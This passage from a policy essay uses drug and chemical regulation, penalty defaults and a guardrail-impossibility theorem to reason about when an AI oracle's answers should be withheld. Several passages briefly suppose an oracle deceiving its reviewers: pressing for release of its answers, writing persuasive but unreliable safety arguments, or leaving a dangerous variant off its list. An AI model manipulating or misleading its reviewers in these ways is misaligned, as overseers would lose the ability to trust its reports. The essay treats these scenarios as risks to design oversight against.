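Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. To find out whether they were, Peltzman looked at how demand for new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand should have dropped once they knew the drugs better, but it barely did. He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to count drugs that were of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative. These made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share fell, but the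 numbers are small, and a difference this size could arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Peltzman concluded that the law had reduced good and bad drugs roughly alike, much as an arbitrary quota would have.

Peltzman estimated that by 1970 patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. Under pessimistic assumptions about doctors, the law saved $100–150 million a year in wasted spending on ineffective drugs, but he thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

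This calculation leaves out the law's effects on safety. Peltzman compared the value of missing drugs with the money wasted on useless ones, and he acknowledged that this method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He studied those separately and reported that they increased the loss. Still, the 5 to 10 per cent figure excludes prevented disasters and delayed cures, the outcomes that matter most for an oracle's undetermined answers.

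Under Peltzman's method, the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 also count as effects of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, and better methods of detecting side effects may have made testing more expensive everywhere. Thalidomide itself may have frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", fewer venturesome drugs would have entered testing.

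Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the effects of these causes from the effect of the law. British companies faced the same science and the same scare. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

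| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes behind the British fall had the same effect in America, the American law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. More detailed estimates by Grabowski and colleagues suggest that regulation multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. They consider this range cautious because regulation, including the cost of meeting American rules, may have caused some of the British fall. After Britain tightened its own law in 1971, output per dollar fell faster there than in America. However, the British figures include only two years before 1962, so the direction of the effect is more certain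 than its size.

The law also delayed drugs that did reach the market, which critics called the "drug lag" behind Europe. Figures from the pharmacologist William Wardell show that the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. After 1962, a growing share of the American discoveries sold in Britain went on sale there first or never reached American patients.

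These counts do not show how many people died waiting, because they count a major cure and a minor sleeping pill equally. A lag is also not always harmful. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and American families benefited from the lag. But regulators hear much more about a drug that injures people than about one that arrives too late, so they have little reason to shorten the wait.

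### Paying for faster review

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or within 6 months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

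Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that this earlier access was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. On these figures, the benefit of faster review was at least three times the harm.

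The economists estimated the financial value of earlier access and converted it into years of life, so the gain is not a count of patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun put the benefit at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the published version of the study, lowered the low end of the benefit range to $14 billion. That is equivalent to about 140,000 life-years and is less than the highest estimate of the harm.

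The harm may also be much larger than they allowed. Their estimate relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and many go unreported. They counted Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used patient records from a Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44 per cent of them fatal. The lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths. If each person who died lost only five years of life, the total would exceed 190,000 life-years, more than three times their upper limit for all the withdrawn drugs together.

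Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, dismissed this estimate of deaths as based on a mathematical model full of assumptions. Nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But if Graham's figures are even roughly right, wrongly approving one drug could cancel the benefits of years of faster decisions.

Target dates may also affect the quality of decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and his colleagues published a study of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. They corrected it after the agency pointed out errors. The corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, cover 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 per cent later received the FDA's most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs.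 The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too.

The correction reduced the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The comparison is between about 13 drugs and about 11, so reclassifying a few more could change the result noticeably. The study also cannot establish that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may spend longest on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs might be riskier however long the review took.

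The finding is still a warning for anyone drafting a default-withhold rule. The FDA's targets did not bring back automatic approval. When the agency misses a target, the drug stays off the market, just as an overdue answer would stay withheld. So if the deadlines did cause the extra safety problems, they did so by leading reviewers to approve drugs too readily. Keeping overdue answers withheld would not remove the pressure that deadlines put on reviewers.

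### Exits from strict proof

Since 1992 the FDA has also approved some drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence, through a procedure called accelerated approval. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug improves a measurement likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. It must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

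Withdrawing a drug can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial reported no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the drug until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before it grants approval, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal.

Expanded access is an exception that lets a doctor request an unapproved drug for a patient who cannot wait for approval. The patient must have a serious illness, no satisfactory alternative and no way to join a trial. The FDA allows nearly all such requests, but the manufacturer can refuse to supply the drug. The exception does not approve the drug for anyone else. It exists because a dying patient has more to lose from delay and less to lose from a bad drug. The same reasoning is used in calculations that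 allow more error in trials for deadlier diseases.

The FDA changed its evidence requirements more broadly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, beginning with monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target), and to rely more on computer models and tests on human cells. Later that year it described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to one patient or a very small group. Doctors in Philadelphia had recently treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. Under the pathway, success in a few consecutive patients can support approval if the treatment acts on a known biological cause of the disease.

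In early 2026, the agency's leaders said they would usually require one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. A 1997 law had already allowed this in some cases.

These relaxations would do little for the oracle's molecule. Reviewers can accept fewer patients or fewer trials when they understand why a treatment should work, because their knowledge of the biology supplies part of the evidence. The only explanation for the molecule comes from the oracle, and nobody can check it. A reviewer who accepted that explanation as a plausible mechanism would be relying on the system whose answer was under review. The molecule would therefore need more direct testing than an ordinary drug.

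### What carries over to an oracle's answers

The company developing a drug pays for the evidence, but an oracle's answer may have no such sponsor. The doctors who asked for the cancer molecule may have neither a patent nor the money for toxicity tests. A default-withhold rule would then hold the molecule indefinitely, even if ordinary tests could show that it was safe. Answers that help poor patients, or help everyone slightly, are especially likely to lack a sponsor. Drafters should therefore set up a fund to pay for testing such answers, and let its staff apply for the answers' release.

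Funding the reviewers needs similar care. In 2008, company fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News. Many companies share that cost, so no single company can cut off the agency's funding. An AI developer that paid the reviewers of its oracle might be their only source of income. If an independent body paid them from a levy it collected from all developers, each developer would have less influence.

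Trials on volunteers can assess only part of the danger. If a hospital wanted to give the molecule to patients, it would have to follow drug law anyway, and the FDA would examine the risk of injury. The oracle's reviewers could leave much of that question to the agency and concentrate on whether someone could use the recipe, or a variant of it, as a poison. No clinical trial can answer that, because the threat comes from people outside the trial. The energy device is even harder to test this way, because although a small prototype is the nearest thing to a small dose, the people living near the first full-sized device would not have volunteered.

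Drug regulators can also correct some of their mistakes. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, though it could not undo the heart attacks. Nobody can withdraw a recipe once people have copied it, so accelerated approval is a poor model for publishing an undetermined answer. Accelerated approval could suit a treatment whose recipe stays in the restricted setting, because doctors could stop giving it to patients if a later trial failed.

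The rule on silence carries over with little change. A small test inside the restricted setting can begin if nobody objects within 30 days, provided that reviewers can stop it and that a failure would harm nobody outside. Releasing an answer should always require explicit approval.

The economists' methods may be harder to apply to AI answers. Grabowski and colleagues could estimate the cost of the American law because British companies worked under a different one. If every developer withheld the same kinds of answer, nobody could make that comparison. As a substitute, the people running the rule could choose some withheld answers at random each year and pay for full tests of them inside the restricted setting. Among the answers those tests could settle, the results would show what share had been wrongly withheld.

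## When ignorance pays: the example of chemical law

For forty years, American law treated industrial chemicals roughly the opposite way from drugs. A company could sell a chemical unless the government showed that it was dangerous, and nobody had to test it first. The European Union adopted the reverse rule in 2006, and the United States moved partway toward it in 2016. Comparing these laws helps show whether the choice of default affects how much anyone learns about a chemical's dangers, a question that drug law leaves open.

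### The American law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers the chemicals in products such as plastics, solvents and cleansers. Companies were already selling about 62,000 of them when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, and the law let them continue. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did not find an unreasonable risk and act on it in that time, the company could begin, much as a drug could go on sale under the 1938 law. The company had to hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run any tests.

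EPA could order tests only after making several findings, which Stephenson (2006) described to the Senate in *Chemical Regulation*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. The agency then had to propose a rule, consider comments and issue a final version, which took between 2 and 10 years. If EPA knew almost nothing about a chemical, it had trouble showing a possible risk and therefore ordering the tests that would have revealed one.

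The agency rarely used this power. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that in the Act's first 15 years EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them. By 2006, according to Stephenson, it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 and had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. To restrict a chemical, EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk with substantial evidence, and its officials said this standard discouraged them from trying. The number banned or restricted was still five in 2013, when GAO's *Chemical Regulation* noted that a court had reversed the agency's 1989 rule against asbestos.

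Most of the 62,000 chemicals may be harmless, so these low counts do not prove that the Act let many dangerous ones through. But without tests, neither EPA nor the producers could tell which ones were harmless.

EPA did better with new chemicals, because it could act before a company had built its production line. It took some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 of them. Since companies generally sent no toxicity data, the agency estimated toxicity by comparing each new chemical with known ones of similar structure. Stephenson warned that these estimates were not always accurate and depended on having data for a similar chemical. The method would help least with a chemical unlike any already studied, which the oracle's cancer molecule may be.

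### Why a producer may prefer not to test

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that producers often do better by not finding out whether their products are harmful. People who sue over an illness normally have to prove that a chemical caused it, and they cannot do so if nobody has studied its long-term effects. Tests cost money, and a bad result would give those people the evidence they lack. The company would also have to tell EPA if the result showed a substantial risk, though the 1976 Act does not require it to look for such evidence. A good result would gain the company little, since it can already sell the chemical.

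Some invented figures show the size of this incentive. A chemical will earn its producer *V* = $50 million. Tests would cost *c* = $2 million and have a chance *p* = 10 per cent of revealing harm, which would then cost the producer *L* = $30 million in compensation and lost sales. If the chemical is harmful and the producer does not test it, the chance that someone else discovers the harm is *q* = 5 per cent. When the producer can sell an untested chemical, its expected earnings are:

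- without tests: *V* − *pqL* = $49.85 million
- with tests: *V* − *c* − *pL* = $45 million

The producer loses *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* by testing, so it is worse off even if the tests are free. Under a rule that keeps untested chemicals off the market, the producer earns nothing without tests. With them it can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*, or $43 million, so it tests. But if the chemical would earn only $2 million, the expected earnings before testing would be $1.8 million, less than the tests cost, and the producer would drop a chemical that was very probably harmless.

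The calculation assumes that a harm costs the producer the same whenever it is discovered, but early tests may let a company change its product before it injures thousands of people. Testing can then pay under either default, if someone else would probably have discovered the harm later. Asbestos makers were in this position, because asbestos causes a cancer that is otherwise very rare. If a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, nobody may ever make the connection, and Wagner's argument applies in full.

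Stephenson's finding that companies rarely tested new chemicals voluntarily fits her argument, though some may just have wanted to save money. But when EPA asked companies in 1998 to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 older chemicals that they made or imported in large amounts, they agreed for all but about 200. Public pressure can evidently produce some data without a change in the default. EPA would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting any of those chemicals.

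Wagner proposed that a producer that had not done basic safety tests should have to prove that its chemical did not cause the illness blamed on it. This would sometimes make a company pay for an illness it had not caused, but the company could avoid that risk by testing. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) again calls for liability rules that force companies to investigate what they have chosen not to know.

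An AI developer would face the same incentive under a default-release rule. It could release answers whose danger was undetermined but not those found to be hazardous, so a developer hoping to sell the energy device would do best not to ask weapons physicists about it. A default-withhold rule removes the developer's reason to avoid asking, although reviewers may have their own reasons not to find out.

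### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) took effect in June 2007. Its principle is "no data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Unlike the American Act, REACH requires data on old chemicals as well as new ones, although it exempts some substances, including polymers.

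A company starts by collecting existing studies and sharing data with other producers of the same chemical. It fills any gaps with new tests, or argues that results for a similar chemical apply. For the longer animal studies, it must propose the test and wait for ECHA's decision. It then submits a file, and ECHA checks that nothing is missing. If ECHA does not object within three weeks, the company may go ahead. The more of the chemical a company makes or imports, the more data it must provide.

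| Tonnes a year | Main additions to the file | Usual deadline for chemicals already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties, effects on skin, a bacterial test for genetic damage, toxicity to small water animals and algae | May 2018 |
| 10–100 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety report | May 2018 |
| 100–1,000 | A 90-day animal study, a study of birth defects | May 2013 |
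| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and birth defects, sometimes a cancer study | November 2010 |

Tonnage is a rough measure of how many people a chemical will reach. Drafters of a rule for AI answers have no such measure, because one leaked copy of the energy design can be copied a million times for free.

REACH produced far more data than the American Act. Companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals by the last deadline in 2018, but many of the files were poor. According to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*, ECHA had completed 1,130 checks on files for chemicals above 100 tonnes by the end of 2013, and 69 per cent of the files it evaluated broke the rules. ECHA chose some of those files because they looked worrying, so the figure probably exaggerates the problem.

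Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the country's environment agency examined a wider set of files, judging each one separately on each property, such as whether the chemical damages genes. For chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, an average of 19 per cent of files failed on a given property, and the researchers could not decide on about 37 per cent. Whole files did worse, since one gap is enough to fail. *REACH Compliance*, a report for the German environment ministry (BMUV), describes one screening in which only one file met every requirement and 42 per cent remained without a firm conclusion. In many of the undecided files, companies had borrowed data from similar chemicals or argued that they did not need a test.

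Those undecided files resemble undetermined answers, and the chemicals they described were on sale anyway. REACH requires a company to submit data before it sells a chemical, but it does not require ECHA to find the chemical safe. If drafters applied "no data, no market" to an oracle's answers, an undetermined answer would be released once enough data about it had been submitted.

The low rate of checking made weak files attractive. The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of files. Suppose proper tests again cost $2 million, a weak file costs $50,000, and a company caught with one only has to do the tests. With a 5 per cent chance of a check, the weak file costs $150,000 on average. Honest testing would be cheaper only if getting caught cost the company more than $39 million. If ECHA checked 30 per cent of files, that threshold would fall to $6.5 million.

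ECHA has moved in this direction. In 2018 it requested more information in 211 of 286 evaluations, then announced plans to check about 30 per cent of registered substances by 2027, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. Most companies supply the missing data once ECHA orders them to, as CIRS Group's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018) noted. By then, however, they have already been selling the chemical on weak evidence.

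Larger changes are now unlikely for some time. The European Commission had planned a general revision of REACH, but its scrutiny board gave the impact assessment a negative opinion in September 2025. In April 2026 the Commission said it would not propose a revision for now, according to El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026). REACH remains in force. National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) reports that polymer registration no longer appears to be under consideration, though the Commission can still make technical changes.

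### The American reform of 2016

In 2016 Congress barred companies from starting production of a new chemical until EPA has made a finding about its risk and taken any action the finding requires. Before the reform, EPA made findings on about 20 per cent of notices and dropped the other 80 per cent from review, which let those chemicals go to market. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, having to make a finding on every notice increased the agency's workload about fivefold.

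The agency's funding for this work stayed roughly level for the next six years. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022, EPA typically completed less than 10 per cent of its reviews within 90 days. EPA blamed a shortage of staff. An overworked agency now delays chemicals that it would have let through under the old law.

By July 2025, EPA had completed 2,299 cases under the new law.

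| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA allowed the chemical or use without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| EPA allowed it with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| EPA refused it, or required tests first | 23 | 1% |
| The company withdrew its notice | 473 | 21% |

EPA rarely refuses a new chemical outright, even when it cannot assess the risk. When information is insufficient, the law lets it issue an order that, for example, limits how much of the chemical a company may make. Such an order is the most common outcome for a new chemical, but it would not work for a published answer, because inspectors can enforce a limit at a factory but not on everybody who has read the oracle's recipe.

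EPA seems to have changed the standard of proof while the wording of the law stayed the same. It allowed 16 per cent of completed cases without restrictions in the 2017 fiscal year, 66 per cent in 2019 and 14 per cent in 2023. The mix of chemicals may have changed a little, but such large differences suggest that officials read "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" in different ways. A default-withhold rule with equally loose wording could become strict or lenient whenever the reviewers changed.

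Companies also sent fewer notices, down from 450 in 2017 to 202 in 2019 and 192 in 2024. The longer reviews may not be the only cause, because new fees took effect in October 2018. Companies may have abandoned some useful chemicals and some that they could not defend, and the totals do not separate the two.

Companies can still sell chemicals that were already on the market while EPA studies the risk, and most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on its list have never had a full evaluation. After the opening stage of the first ten evaluations, EPA missed nearly all its deadlines. A company with a safer substitute may therefore wait a year for permission while its competitor sells the more dangerous original. Reviewers could put an oracle's answers at the same disadvantage if they compared them with perfect safety instead of with the treatments and power plants already in use.

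The backlog had barely shrunk by 2026. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counts 571 pending submissions on 1 June, down from 584 in January. So far that year, EPA had found only 13 chemicals, microorganisms or new uses unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It had issued no test orders since October 2024. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents producers, reported early in the year that 307 of 446 new chemicals under review had waited at least 365 days. A count of pending cases exaggerates the typical wait, because slow cases stay in the count longer, but GAO's figures for completed reviews also show widespread delay.

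Committees in both houses of Congress drafted changes to the Act in 2026. More than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reported that, with elections approaching, Congress postponed the changes and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December. In September a federal appeals court ruled that EPA must judge each use of an existing chemical separately. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) says the agency sent a matching rule for White House review in November.

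### Penalty defaults

In a 1989 article, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for a rule that fills a gap in a contract with a term at least one party would not want. This gives that party a reason to reveal information by agreeing to something else. Lawmakers often choose a term that the better-informed party would not want.

Their best-known example comes from an English case of 1854. A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and the carrier taking the shaft away for replacement was late. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. A mill owner who knows that delay would be ruinous therefore has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, who can then take more care or charge more.

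Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applied the idea to environmental law, where companies usually know more than regulators. One of his five American examples is California's Proposition 65. A business must warn people before exposing them to a listed cause of cancer or reproductive harm, unless it can show that the exposure is too small to matter. This gives businesses a reason to produce data on safe levels. But a penalty default fails if the party would rather accept the penalty than produce the information, and many businesses display a warning without measuring anything because printing one is cheap.

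The 1976 Act came close to a penalty default set against the wrong party. When nobody produced evidence, EPA lost, although it knew less than the producers and needed years of procedure to learn more. Under REACH and the 2016 reform, the producer risks losing its market instead. These laws also require more of the informed party than contract law does. The mill owner already knows about the lost profits and only has to mention them, while a chemical company may have to spend millions finding out what its product does.

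### Who should have to speak for an oracle's answer?

The oracle may have more information about its answer than anyone else, including whether the cancer molecule has a poisonous variant. But it loses nothing when reviewers hold back an answer, unless its developer trains it to seek the release of its answers. That training would give it an incentive to persuade the reviewers, which is the kind of incentive Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle to remove. A penalty default aimed at the oracle would therefore either have no effect or make its answers less trustworthy.

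Reviewers can still ask the oracle for claims that chemists can test, such as how the molecule will behave in an experiment nobody has run, or which variants are most likely to be poisonous. Correct predictions would show that the oracle understood something about the molecule, but it could predict every experiment correctly and still leave the most poisonous variant off its list.

The doctors who asked for the molecule have a great deal to lose, because their patients will die without a treatment. They can produce good evidence about which patients need it and how hospitals would guard the recipe, and they can commission toxicity tests if they have the money. But they know no more about the biology than the reviewers do, so pressuring them will not reveal it.

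That leaves the developer as the best target in most cases. It has the training records, the oracle's other answers and the results of its own safety tests. It can ask the oracle thousands more questions, and it usually has more money than the person asking. Whether it will use these advantages depends on how it earns money. If hospitals pay a fixed subscription, one held answer costs the developer almost nothing. If they would pay $50 million for a licence to use the molecule, the earlier calculation applies and the developer has good reason to spend $2 million on tests.

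A developer might profit when reviewers hold an answer. If it could use the energy design in its own power stations while the rule kept it from everyone else, the developer would have a monopoly and no reason to prove the design safe. The American law on new chemicals prevents a similar problem by forbidding both commercial manufacture and sale until EPA makes its finding. A default-withhold rule should likewise stop the developer from using a held answer outside the restricted setting.

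Reviewers must also be able to check the developer's evidence. Suppose one developer has a harmless energy device and another has a device that can explode. Each can have its oracle write a persuasive safety argument for $50,000, so reviewers can't use the argument to determine which device is harmless. Testing the devices to destruction in a laboratory that the reviewers choose could distinguish them, if the danger shows up at laboratory scale. The developer should pay for the test but should not decide which results the reviewers see.

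If no such test exists, the rule cannot make a developer produce information that nobody has, and raising the developer's losses will not help. Raising them may even do harm, because a developer that cannot satisfy the rule can still try to weaken it. El Español reported a campaign group's estimate that large chemical companies and their associations declare spending about €46.5 million a year on lobbying in Europe, some 60 per cent more than in 2020.

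## Deciding which answers can be certified at all

Reviewers can test some kinds of answers better than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but not a plan for ending a war. A correct answer may still be dangerous to release, so a rule that released every answer a machine can check and held the rest would not ensure safety.

### Correct but dangerous answers

Some of the encryption that protects online banking relies on large published numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes with an ordinary computer. If an oracle returned the two primes behind a bank's number, a reviewer could multiply them to confirm the answer in a fraction of a second, but anyone who read the answer could impersonate the bank.

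A working attack on software is also easy to check, because a reviewer only has to run it. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of the web, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, attempts to exploit the flaws surged, and some organisations took their sites offline.

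Mathematics provides the largest test so far of how a developer handles answers that a machine can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

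The next day, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that they came from a group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but three manuscripts are weak evidence.

None of this checking was about harm. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers proofs, citations, computing costs and future workshops. It does not mention a review for hazards, though the company may have carried one out. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel it formed to give AI companies independent advice, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) makes five recommendations for the initial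 release of results that nobody yet understands, covering attribution and readable writing, public repositories, disclosure of prompts and costs, formal proofs, and how the company chose its problems. None addresses whether someone could misuse a result, and the group's first principle is that companies should release significant results as soon as possible.

That omission is reasonable for most mathematics, because it is hard to see how a theorem about colouring graphs could hurt anyone. But The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release worried some of the world's leading experts on encryption. Later that autumn, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might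 break encryption. The Free Press Journal adds that he warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and that OpenAI had not confirmed the report.

On the day the report appeared, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to survive attacks by quantum computers. Its unreleased models had helped to find the results, which Anthropic said had no practical consequences for today's security systems. A proof checker could not have established that, because it depends on which systems people use and how an attacker might adapt the results. Someone who knows about both has to judge it.

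A correct answer can be safer or more dangerous than an incorrect one, depending on what it claims. Reviewers would worry much less about the oracle's molecule if they could confirm that it cures cancer without injuring patients. But confirming the physics behind the energy device would give them more reason to worry, because a working design is more useful to someone building a weapon.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

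A Lean proof is incomplete evidence even of correctness. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms, but a person has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A reviewer who approved the paper because the code ran without errors would still have approved an argument that no machine had checked.

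In late October, OpenAI withheld a 1,147-page proof because of doubts about its correctness. The company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists would decide what to do with the proof and wanted first "to be convinced that it is correct". A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon quotes an AGMAI statement, apparently about this proof, that the Lean version is complete by OpenAI's own account and so there is no scientific reason for further delay. Both sides were arguing about whether the proof was correct. Under a default-withhold rule, someone would also have to assess what a reader could do with it, which might take an afternoon for Yang-Mills theory.

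### A theorem about perfect guards

People have to judge harm one answer at a time, so a developer might want to replace them with software that never makes a mistake. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when such software can exist. The paper is a first-version preprint from November 2026, but its central proof is short and rests on standard results.

They treat every answer as a finite string of symbols and a policy as a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, either "block" or "pass". They define three properties:

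- A *sound* guard blocks every forbidden output.
- A *permissive* guard passes every permitted output.
- An *exact* guard is both sound and permissive.

Under a default-withhold rule, a guard is sound if it never wrongly releases an answer and permissive if it never wrongly withholds one. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but it is difficult to be both.

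The theorem assumes that every finite string is a possible output. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, a guard that lets no forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that never blocks a permitted output must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

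If a policy is decidable, a guard can run the algorithm that decides it. To prove the converse, suppose an engineer has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular string. She runs the AI on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces that string. The search always ends, because every string is a possible output. She then gives the string and its prompt to the guard, which always answers correctly. This procedure works for any string, so the policy is decidable.

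A sound guard for an undecidable policy must block infinitely many permitted strings. If it blocked only finitely many, an engineer could list them and build a new guard that passes everything on the list and otherwise follows the old one. The new guard would be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. By the same argument, a permissive guard must pass infinitely many forbidden strings.

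Some policies that people care about are undecidable, such as a ban on programs that wipe a disk. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* in isolation and then wipes the disk. The new program violates the ban if and only if *M* eventually stops. An algorithm that could recognise every violation could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

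For programs, finding harm is also different from certifying safety. If a program will wipe the disk, someone who runs it for long enough in a sealed computer will see it happen. But a program that has run for a year without wiping the disk might still wipe it tomorrow. Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can even list all the harmless programs. So if reviewers follow a fixed procedure that never certifies a harmful program, some harmless programs will stay undetermined however long they work.

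### Limits of the theorem

Real AI systems have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. In principle, a guard could be exact by looking up each output in a complete table of forbidden strings. The table would be enormous, because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10<sup>2,000</sup> different outputs of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can work out the right table for every length. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether a perfect guard exists for a particular real system, but it doesn't show how to build one.

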